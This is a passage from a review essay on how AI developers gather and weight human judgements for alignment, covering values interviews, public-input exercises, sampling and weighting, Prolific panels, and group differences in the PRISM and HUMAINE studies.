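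Klingefjord and colleagues found some sign of this. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in those conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The finding concerns a single value, which came up in only about 13 of those conversations (22%).

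The other results also have less favorable explanations. Participants chose cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which the researchers took as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, but the researchers showed it to them between a value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, so they could see that theirs ranked above at least one other.

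Another weakness is that the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story may sway the vote. They left unresolved conflicts, about 4% of cases, out of the graph and ignored one small loop of arrows. They had not yet trained a model on the result, so they hadn't tested whether a chatbot that followed the graph would give better advice.

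### Posts that already exist

Researchers can collect personal accounts from forum posts without recruiting or interviewing anyone. On Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, users describe a conflict from their own lives, ask "Am I the Asshole?", and receive verdicts from other users. *Scruples* (2020), a dataset for research on moral judgement, took 32,766 of these anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts from an archive of Reddit. The mean is 19 verdicts per anecdote, but the median is eight because popular posts attract far more than the rest. The dataset records how many people gave each verdict, so researchers can distinguish a five-to-three split from a unanimous judgement.

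For 94% of the anecdotes, the dataset also states the action being judged, such as "not inviting my brother to my wedding" (an invented example). The anecdotes average about 410 tokens, or roughly 300 words, and contain most of the details that persuaded readers. Training a model on only the action and the verdict teaches it that a kind of act is wrong, when readers may have objected to how this person did it.

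Forum users also judge a dispute from only one party's account. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), earlier research found that men and older people tend to receive harsher responses, and that discussions of relationships and work are often more supportive. These differences could reflect readers' prejudice or differences in what people post about. The community also grew quickly, from 234 posts in 2014 to 134,915 in 2020, so the verdicts in any sample depend partly on the collection date.

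The forum's posters were asking about their own conduct, not advising an AI company. Researchers can test whether a model predicts the forum's verdicts, but a verdict doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer the same person. Someone who has just fallen out with their brother, for example, might benefit more from being asked what they want to happen next than from a verdict.

### Asking the public about an AI's rules

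Companies can also ask people directly how an AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans through Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers selected statements by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand into a constitution, and trained a model on its principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the model as performing as well as, or even better than, one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, but objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule.

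The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles from the public. It is less clear how much those principles shaped its answers. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the statements with broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people could vote for the second and want opposite answers about abortion. As *C3AI* (2025) noted, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so participants whose statements were included in the constitution could not know whether they had changed any of its answers.

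OpenAI asked people to judge specific AI answers for *Collective alignment* (2025), which concerns the Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked four AI answers by personal preference, explained the ranking, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote rubric items of their own. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their native language, and they did not have to read the Model Spec.

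OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers based on its interpretation of the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Because the Model Spec is loosely worded, the 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so the figure may overstate how far the public agrees with the Model Spec itself.

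The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into rules. In the automated version, a model proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher worked out from one conversation that participants would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this. But a researcher could not read the responses this closely if a million people took part.

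The exercise led to modest changes in the rules. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, one change replaced wording that allowed "general" persuasive political content with wording that allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. The new text still bans exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. OpenAI declined to allow more tailored political content, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. It postponed another popular proposal, erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more work on safeguards. Participants had judged each answer in isolation and had no occasion to weigh such risks, and OpenAI did not consult them on the final proposals. In 2026 OpenAI said that it was still investing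 in this kind of public feedback.

Anthropic has moved towards very large-scale interviews, using an AI interviewer that it built from Claude and tested on 1,250 professionals. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the central question as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer also asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI might develop in ways that went against it.

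Claude then sorted the answers. It could record several worries per person (the average was 2.3) but only one main hope. Someone who wanted both evenings with their children and a cure for a daughter's illness would count towards only one of these hopes. One participant published a full interview transcript in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, which shows how much conversation can be reduced to a single label.

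The follow-up questions also affected the results. Many people first mentioned productivity at work, then family or free time when the interviewer asked what they hoped being more productive would make possible. That may have been their real reason, though the question also encourages people to give a more admirable answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants were active Claude users and that the interview asked about hopes before fears, both of which could have made the answers more positive.

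Anthropic said that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it did not report a specific change to Claude's rules. It also announced a further study of Claude's effect on users' wellbeing. According to its privacy information, Anthropic may also use the answers to improve its models. In both the Model Spec exercise and the Claude interviews, the company that collected the views decided what to do with them. In a later Anthropic study, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

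### One account on its way to a test

The invented patient from earlier stopped taking an antidepressant last spring, partly out of embarrassment. Suppose a chatbot interviews this patient, a model summarises the conversation, a researcher extracts a principle from the summary, and a colleague writes a test case.

| Stage | Text | What is lost or added |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | "I felt well, and my sister had seen the box and made a joke. I was embarrassed. I did ring the surgery, twice, and gave up on hold. Everyone told me to ring the doctor. Nobody asked about the embarrassment." | Anything the patient has forgotten, prefers not to mention or did not think relevant |
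| Summary | "I stopped my antidepressant because I felt ashamed of needing it. People told me to see my doctor, but nobody understood how I felt." | The joke and the phone calls are gone. Embarrassment has become shame, and "nobody asked" has become "nobody understood". |
| Principle | "When users feel ashamed of taking medication, show empathy and encourage them to consult their doctor." | The need to ask is gone. Advice that the patient had already tried to follow is now the solution. |
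| Test case | A user writes, "I'm ashamed of taking antidepressants and want to stop." Rubric: "Shows empathy: +5 points"; "Recommends seeing a doctor: +5 points" | The user volunteers what the patient kept quiet, so the AI never has to find it out. |

A model can earn full marks on this test by writing a kind sentence and then telling the patient what everyone else did. No single step looks careless, and the summary would probably pass a quick check by the patient. A better test would open with the question people actually ask ("I feel fine now. Can I just stop taking it?"), give points for asking what prompted it, and have the user reply that they can't get through to the surgery. It should still give points for advising the user to speak to the prescriber.

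Whoever writes the better test needs the patient's original words. Skeggs and colleagues suggest that their tool could store these with the finished story, the parts the model extracted, the version the person chose and any edits they requested. Participants in the short-story and values studies could correct the model's wording, but that check comes before anyone has written a test. The patient could also help after the test is written. Showing them an answer that scores ten out of ten, and asking whether it would have helped, would quickly expose the problem.

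### Memory, eloquence and the model's own words

Personal accounts are worth this trouble because they include people's reasons. The patient's account suggests two reasons why sound advice failed, and a rater working through a list of prompts might never think of one of them, the telephone queue. Knowing people's reasons can also reduce disagreement. A vote on abortion would have recorded two opposing camps, but the interviews about values produced criteria that a single reply could meet.

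People remember selectively and tend to tell stories in which they behaved reasonably. None of the four methods establishes whether the events took place as described, and attention checks only catch people who aren't reading the questions. Asking about recent events, as *Youth Perspectives on Social Media Harms* did, gives people less time to forget. The importance of accuracy depends on how the accounts are used. A designer can still learn what patients find embarrassing from a sincere but faulty memory, but not how often surgeries leave callers on hold.

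Klingefjord and colleagues argue that questions about past choices make it harder to pass off a slogan as a value, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what following it involves. In support, they report that participants whose first messages sounded ideological felt as well represented by their cards as other participants did. But a person could also feel well represented by a card that flatters them.

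Any method that relies on typed answers also favours people who write easily, and a forum favours those who enjoy telling a story to strangers. Interviews in many languages help with one part of this problem. The short-story tool addresses another, since it is meant to work for people of any writing ability, but the model embellished mostly when answers were very brief. The people who most need help with writing are therefore the most likely to have feelings they never expressed added to their stories, and choosing among three versions doesn't protect them if all three contain the same addition. A developer could mark every phrase that came from the model, so whoever later turns the story into a principle can tell which words the person supplied.

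## What would make the data representative, and of whom?

Whether a collection holds 40 contractors' rankings or 80,000 interviews, it can stand for other people only in some respects. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that "representative" can mean typical, proportionate, inclusive or simply accurate, and concluded that the word "can rarely stand alone". A claim that others can check has four parts:

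- **Target population:** the people for whom the data should stand, such as adults living in the UK.
- **Sampling frame:** the list or pool from which the collector can actually draw participants, such as the UK members of a crowd platform.
- **Selection method:** how some members of the frame end up in the data, for example by lottery or by accepting a paid task before others do.
- **Quantity:** what the collector wants to estimate, such as the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B.

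The same raters can represent a population well on one question and poorly on another. A platform's members may be a fair guide to whether a sentence is hard to read, but a poor one to whether people would trust a chatbot with a medical question, because people who distrust AI have less reason to sign up to rate it. A claim that data are representative also needs to include the date they were collected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that developers may have to ask affected people again at intervals, as AI, laws and public attitudes change.

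### Whose views should count?

Writers on alignment data often don't specify which population the data should represent. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) ask in a footnote whether the target population is the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects, and leave the question to later work. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists six candidate groups, including policymakers and the organisations that deploy a system. Four populations have the strongest claims to be represented by raters.

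**Current users** are directly affected by the chatbot's answers, and a company can reach them cheaply. They are the obvious people to ask whether an explanation of side effects is clear. But people who found the chatbot cold, or couldn't use it in their own language, have already left or never started using it. A survey of the remaining users will therefore tend to show that they are satisfied. If the developer trains on their preferences and drives more people away, the next survey may show even higher satisfaction.

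**The people of a country** have a claim to be represented when a question resembles legislation, such as whether a chatbot may write campaign messages aimed at particular voters. Democracies settle such questions by giving everyone an equal say, and a census shows how many people each group contains. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) takes this approach in Germany and the United States, on the grounds that public preferences about how AI is governed increasingly matter to AI's success. The main objection is that models are used across borders, so a model shaped by Americans' judgements will also answer people in Kenya who had no say. Even within one country, an equal say gives people who will never take an antidepressant as much influence over a model's advice about antidepressants as people who depend on them.

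**Everyone affected** includes people who never use the product. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patient has a stake in those notes, and family members, insurers and hospital administrators may too. It seems unfair to ignore people who bear the consequences just because someone else wrote the prompt. But nobody has a list of everyone affected to sample from, or an official count to compare a sample with. Ziems and colleagues offer no formula for choosing among these groups, but suggest considering who has been missing from design decisions and who is most likely to be harmed. In practice, a sample may include only the groups its designers thought of.

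The data could represent **the people most at risk** from a bad answer, whose objections would barely affect an average over the whole public. Careless advice about stopping an antidepressant, for example, is harmless to most readers but dangerous to someone with a history of severe relapse. But somebody has to decide who is at risk before asking anyone, and the members of the group will disagree among themselves. What a person in crisis wants to hear may also fail to protect them.

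The target population can vary with what is being judged. Users can judge whether an answer about stopping antidepressants is clear, and people who have tried to stop can judge whether it deals with the difficulties they met. How far a chatbot should go in overriding an adult's stated wishes is closer to a question for the general public. Whether stopping suddenly is dangerous is a matter of medical fact, which a sample of opinions can't settle.

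Making a sample resemble a population does not give that population any power over the result. Chasalow and Levy describe how in 1862 an American farming magazine began asking readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were useful because they were unlike their neighbours. After problems with accuracy in the 1920s, the department asked farmers only about their own farms, and eventually turned to random sampling. This solved a statistical problem but ended the department's long relationship with its volunteers, and the figures came to serve government planning more than the farmers. A developer's raters could likewise match a country's population exactly and still have no say in what the developer does with their ratings.

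### From a population to a group of raters

Coverage error is the mismatch between the target population and the sampling frame. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in research on online behaviour, points out that this error exists before anyone draws a sample. If a developer wants the views of all adults but recruits through a website, people without internet access cannot take part, however carefully the developer selects from the rest.

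Self-selection happens when people in the frame decide for themselves whether to join. It distorts the result if that decision is related to their answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes. This cyclist is more likely to accept a job labelling photos of possible parking violations, and more likely to see a violation where others don't.

A larger sample doesn't correct a bias in who volunteers. Suppose half of a population prefers answer A and half prefers B, and that 2% of the first group volunteer as raters but only 1% of the second. Two thirds of the volunteers will then prefer A, whether there are 300 of them or 80,000. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, polled a huge number of people and still predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. The list it sampled from did not match the voters, but *balance* (2023), a paper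 on software for weighting surveys, reports that research attributes most of the error to who chose to reply.

One option is **random sampling**, in which the collector chooses whom to invite and everyone in the frame (the group from which the sample is drawn) has a known chance of selection. A random sample can still contain too many older people by chance, but the collector can calculate how large such errors are likely to be. This is why the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in 1934, applied the word "representative" to the method instead of to any one sample. People can still refuse to take part, however. The survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had a clearly defined frame of AI researchers who had papers at leading conferences in 2022 and whose email addresses the team could find. The invitations revealed only that the topic was connected with AI, so people with strong views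 on machine consciousness had no special reason to accept. Only 6.2% of those who received an invitation ended up in the sample.

With **quotas**, the collector sets the number of places for each group, such as 60 women aged 25 to 34, and accepts volunteers until the places are full. The group totals then match the population, but the volunteers within each group are still self-selected.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measured how much the recruitment method affects accuracy in ordinary surveys. In 2021 Pew, which runs a randomly recruited panel itself, asked 29,937 American adults the same questions. Three samples came from panels recruited at random from postal addresses, and three came from online volunteers, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education. Pew weighted all six samples in the same way and compared them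 with 28 government statistics on subjects such as work, health and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the volunteers.

The gap was wider for some groups. On the 25 statistics available by group, the volunteer samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, against 3.6 for both in the random panels. Pew blames much of this on "bogus respondents", who usually answer yes to anything. The random panels did worse on one measure, turnout in the 2020 election. They overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join a survey panel also tend to vote, while the volunteer samples were off by 3 points at most. Such errors are harder to detect in alignment data, because there are no government statistics on which AI answers adults prefer.

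### Weighting 1,000 raters

Post-stratification corrects a sample after collection by making each group count in proportion to its share of the population. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In this invented example, 1,000 raters, too few of them over 55, choose between two answers.

| | Over 55 | 55 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 30% | 70% |
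| Raters | 100 (10%) | 900 (90%) |
| Raters who prefer A | 40 (40%) | 630 (70%) |
| Weight | 0.30/0.10 = 3 | 0.70/0.90 = 0.778 |

The raw result is 67% for answer A (670 out of 1,000). The weighted result is 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 70% = 61%.

Weighting has a cost, because 100 people now speak for 30% of the population and each one's quirks count three times. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision:

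effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 100 × 9 + 900 × 0.605, or about 1,444, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,444, or about 692. The usual 95% margin of error around the 61% grows from 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points, which gives a range of about 57% to 65%.

Now suppose that only 20% of all people over 55 prefer A, and that the 100 older raters were unusual because they were comfortable enough online to join a rating platform. The true figure is 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 70% = 55%. Weighting reduced the error from 12 points to 6, but the true figure is still outside the margin of error. Weighting corrected for the number of older people in the sample, but not for how they differed from older people who hadn't joined. With 10,000 raters recruited in the same way, the margin of error would shrink to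 about one point, but the estimate would still be off by about 6 points.

The collector could also weight by experience with chatbots, but would need reliable figures for how common that experience is among all people over 55. Raters would have to describe themselves truthfully, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that some crowd workers give false demographic details to protect their privacy.

A company that surveys its own users can weight the responses in two steps. For a COVID-19 survey that Facebook ran with two American universities (2020), the first set of weights made the respondents resemble Facebook's users, and the second made those users resemble the general population. An AI company could use its account records for the first step, for instance to check whether heavy users were more likely to accept an interview. It would need outside data for the second step. Weighting cannot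 recover the views of a group that is entirely absent from the sample.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied post-stratification to training data. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. In one training set, each tweet had only three labels from the group more likely to call it offensive and six from the other group. The researchers duplicated each of the three labels so that both groups had six.

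Models trained on unbalanced labels were about as good at choosing between "offensive" and "not offensive" as models trained on representative labels. They were worse at estimating what share of people would be offended, and the copying largely corrected this. The difference is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy score, because a model that estimates 30% when 45% of the public finds a tweet offensive still gives the correct majority label. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying had no clear benefit except on the tweets people disagreed about most.

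The simulation assumed that the available members of each group judged like the rest of the group, so it did not address the problem of the unusual older raters. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. By Kish's formula, the six single labels and three doubled ones count as about eight independent labels, not twelve.

### When to over-sample a small group

A proportional sample is the right choice when the developer wants one overall figure and every group that matters is large enough to show up in the sample. It is a poor way to learn about a small group. If 2% of adults have recently stopped taking an antidepressant (an invented figure), a proportional sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. If half of the 20 prefer answer A, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show which answer most of the group prefers.

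Over-sampling means deliberately recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. With 400 people from the group, the margin of error falls to about 5 points. This is the right design when a decision depends on the group's own answer, as with advice about stopping the medicine. The developer can report that answer separately and still estimate the view of all adults by weighting the 400 back down to 2%. If the other 600 raters come from the rest of the population, the effective sample size for the overall figure is about 624, so that figure is less precise than one from 1,000 raters sampled proportionally. If the developer trains on the pooled judgements without the weights, the group will have 20 times the influence its population share would give it. That may be justified, but it is a decision about whose views should prevail and needs a stated reason.

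Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, combined the two approaches in HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models. They recruited similar numbers of people in each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics in the UK and the United States, then weighted the overall ranking to match the census. They could therefore compare opinions between groups without giving the smallest groups too much weight in the overall ranking.

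Even when the pool of raters is large and varied, a small group in it can have no say in how most answers are rated. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns that when only a few people rate each item, they may all lack the relevant background. If a group makes up 5% of the pool and three randomly chosen raters see each answer, about 86% of the answers (0.95³) get no rating from anyone in the group. A developer could avoid this by choosing raters for their background, for example by sending questions about antidepressants to people who have taken them.

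Recruiting more people from a group does not necessarily make a sample more representative of that group. In Pew's volunteer samples, 19% of Hispanic adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels.

### Prompts, languages and topics

Every preference judgement comes from a person reading particular answers to a particular prompt, so whoever collects the data is sampling prompts and answers as well as people. Even if a perfectly representative sample of the public had judged the answers to InstructGPT's prompts, those prompts would still have reflected what OpenAI's early customers wanted from an AI.

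The choice between proportional sampling and over-sampling also affects test results. Suppose a model handles 95% of ordinary requests well but only 60% of questions about medication, which make up 1% of its traffic. A test that mirrors the traffic gives a score just under 95%, while a test with equal numbers of both gives 77.5%. The first score is a better estimate of the typical user's experience, but the second test makes a dangerous weakness much easier to find. The developer should report which mix it used or give the two scores separately.

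For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to hold six conversations each with language models: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. This mix is good for studying disagreement, but an average over all the conversations doesn't describe everyday use. In HUMAINE, participants chose their own topics. This brings the prompts closer to what they would ask anyway, but differences between groups could come partly from what they chose to discuss.

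A dataset that covers many countries can also seem broader than it is. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English and worked through Prolific. Outside the UK and the United States, Kirk and colleagues set quotas so that each world region would be similarly represented, whatever its population. The quotas brought in people whom other datasets miss, but English speakers on a crowd platform in Mexico are not a random sample of Mexicans. The researchers also told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. PRISM therefore can't show whether people would prefer a longer, more careful answer to, for example, a question about stopping a medicine.

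### Testing a "census-representative" panel

Many alignment studies, including PRISM and the values interviews on abortion, rely on what Prolific calls a representative sample. Prolific offers these samples only for the UK and the United States. The target population is usually the adults of one of these countries, and the sampling frame is the Prolific members who live there and speak the language fluently. Prolific acknowledges that this frame excludes anyone who doesn't use such platforms.

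Prolific's standard representative sample divides people into 50 subgroups by age, sex and a simplified list of ethnicities. Prolific gives each subgroup at least one place, distributes the rest according to the census, and fills them mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. The minimum sample is 300 people, an average of six per subgroup, so a subgroup sometimes has only one person. The oldest age bracket is 55 and over, so people in their late fifties could fill it entirely. If places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop their age limits.

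Prolific also explains how to calculate a "sample accuracy", which measures how well a sample fits its quotas, not how close its answers are to the population's. In its example of 1,000 people, 900 match their intended age, sex and ethnicity, 80 match on two of the three, and 20 on one. That makes 2,880 matches out of 3,000, or 96%. With the right number of people over 55, the 1,000 raters in the earlier example would have scored 100% but could still have been six points wrong about answer A.

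Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, tested whether attitudes to AI in such samples match those in others. In late 2024 they gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans through Prolific's representative option and to 1,099 from several other online panels. The research company Ipsos had matched the second sample to the census on education, income and region as well. After weighting, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

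Kish's formula would not have revealed the problem, because it gave the Prolific sample the larger effective size, 1,269 against 1,023. The Prolific sample was better educated, more liberal and far more used to AI: 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Adjusting for such differences did not reliably close the gap, so the samples must also have differed in ways the researchers had not measured or modelled. The Ipsos sample is an imperfect benchmark, since its members had also joined online panels. The study shows that two samples with a claim to represent the same country can differ by nine points on a policy question, but it does not show exactly what the true figure is.

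The panels are still useful despite these weaknesses. Petrova and colleagues, who work at Prolific, criticise public voting sites for relying on anonymous users who select themselves. Prolific's members also choose their own studies, and Prolific's *What are the advantages and limitations of an online sample?* warns that the topic or the pay may attract unusual participants. But researchers know the members' age, sex and ethnicity, so they can at least correct for those. They could accurately describe such a sample as "UK residents on Prolific, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity", but the method doesn't support calling it "a representative sample of the British public".

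### What the documentation must disclose

Researchers have proposed several templates for describing a dataset. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues developed, include questions about whether the data are a sample from a larger set, how the collectors chose it, and how they checked that it was representative. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, cover the variety of language and the backgrounds of both the people who produced the text and those who labelled it. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 template for crowdsourced labels, adds questions about which perspectives a task needs, how the collectors selected and paid the raters, and how they handled disagreement. None of the three guarantees a good sample, but together they cover most of what a reader needs to test a claim:

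| What to disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Target population and dates of collection | Whom the claim covers and whether it is out of date |
| Platform, countries, languages, entry requirements and pay | Who had no chance of taking part |
| Numbers invited, started, finished and removed, with reasons | How much room there was for self-selection |
| Raters' characteristics, in the same categories as the census | Which groups are missing or need weights |
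| Instructions, and the source and mix of prompts and answers | Whether the material reflects ordinary use or selected hard cases |
| Judgements per rater and raters per item | Whether a few people dominate |
| Weights, effective sample size and rater-level data | What the result would be for another target population |

Dropout can change whom a dataset represents. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) surveyed a sample of 3,187 Americans that matched the adult population on age, sex and ethnicity, then invited them to a labelling task. Only 39% completed it, so the team recruited others from Prolific, who made up more than half of the final 2,784 labellers. The paper reports these details, without which a reader might assume that the labellers matched the population as closely as the original sample did.

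Even if a dataset's raters are demographically representative, its judgements may overrepresent the people who contributed the most. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people in five countries completed a median of 26 conversations each, but one person completed 249. If every conversation counts equally, that person has more than nine times the influence of the median rater.

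Opinion polling provides some evidence in favor of disclosure. Members of a transparency scheme run by the American Association for Public Opinion Research agree to publish their question wording, recruitment methods and weighting. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an analysis that found that polling firms in the scheme outperform those outside it. This may be because careful firms are more willing to join, but data buyers can still use openness as a sign of quality.

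AI developers, by contrast, have come to disclose less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) compares what Anthropic has published about its raters over time. In 2022 the company reported that all of them lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Readers could therefore see that older people and people without degrees were scarce. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic gave only a general statement like the one in its September system card. People outside the company cannot work out from it whom the raters represent, let alone calculate a weight.

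Privacy is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because a rater's age, religion, ethnicity and country may together identify them. PRISM linked each rating to a pseudonymous profile and let participants decline any demographic question. A company that considers even this too risky could publish broad categories and group totals, and let independent researchers recalculate its results on the full data under supervision.

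## How much do judgements differ between groups of people?

Recruiting a balanced panel of raters is useful only if the groups in it judge AI answers differently. Studies that rank models find that the choice of raters can change which model comes first, while other studies find that age, gender, ethnicity and education help little in predicting one person's judgements. These findings are compatible because a small gap between two groups' averages can reverse a close ranking, even when most of the disagreement is between members of the same group.

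### PRISM: who chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023 from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Those models are long out of date, but the dataset still shows how people differ. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. They used the results for three case studies.

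One study tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which of 22 topics people raised in their opening prompts. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Still, people of different backgrounds often asked the same things. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the people asking were at least as mixed as a random draw of participants. One cluster around the question "Does God exist?" contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People who asked nearly the same question still preferred different answers.

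Another case study compared model rankings, using 6,669 conversations from participants who had completed equal numbers of each conversation type. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional differences are probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models.

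In their last case study, Kirk and colleagues let a small group pick the model it rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited a larger population. Groups of 10 or 20 picked a poor model more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, 100 men made a worse choice for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. A group of 100 white participants seemed to make a slightly better choice than a mixed group for the whole population, but a worse one for non-white participants. No model suited everyone, and Americans chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% that chance would give.

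### HUMAINE: a larger test, and an effect of age

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the United States for HUMAINE, a census-weighted comparison of 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models, side by side, for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and overall. The study's 22 strata are three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the UK.

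The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for the rater's background. Every AI model has a baseline skill θ, plus an adjustment u that adds up the effects of a rater's age, ethnicity and politics. When models i and j meet, the advantage of i is

η = (θi − θj) + (ui − uj)/√3

and the three possible outcomes have the probabilities

P(i wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η)/Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

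ν controls how common ties are, and dividing by √3 keeps three combined adjustments on the same scale as one. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning it estimates all groups at once and pulls each group's adjustment towards the average unless the data support a clear difference, so a few odd votes can't make one group look dramatically different.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The clearest example is Mistral's Magistral Medium. In the United States it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while in the UK it ranked second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people. Older people also declared more ties overall,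 12.5% compared with 9.7% in the youngest group.

These figures are averages across models. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preference could move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues don't compare the shifts with those between randomly formed groups of the same size, so it is hard to say whether the 1.3-place shift for ethnicity is more than noise. The age effect is about twice as large, so it is less likely to be noise.

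The differences between age groups might still come from the subjects people talked about, because HUMAINE let participants choose their own. Health was the most common subject (12.9% of conversations), followed by sport and technology. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an analysis of votes on LMArena, found that model rankings there change with the kind of prompt.

Prolific, which sells access to participants, ran the study and has a commercial interest in showing that participants' backgrounds matter. It has published the data, so others can check the result. The study covered only two countries and three demographic characteristics, leaving out gender, education and income. The formula also assumes that age has the same effect for people of every political affiliation. A check on tie rates supported this for the United States, where combinations of age and politics explained only 7% of the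 variation. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity explained about 50%, though some of those groups were very small, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

### Smaller differences in social advice

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation between groups. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better of two actions. All ten people who judged the Iceland dilemma advised waiting, while other dilemmas split people evenly.

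The researchers then calculated how often each group chose the action that showed a given trait, such as the empathetic reply over the detached one.

| Trait | England | United States | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
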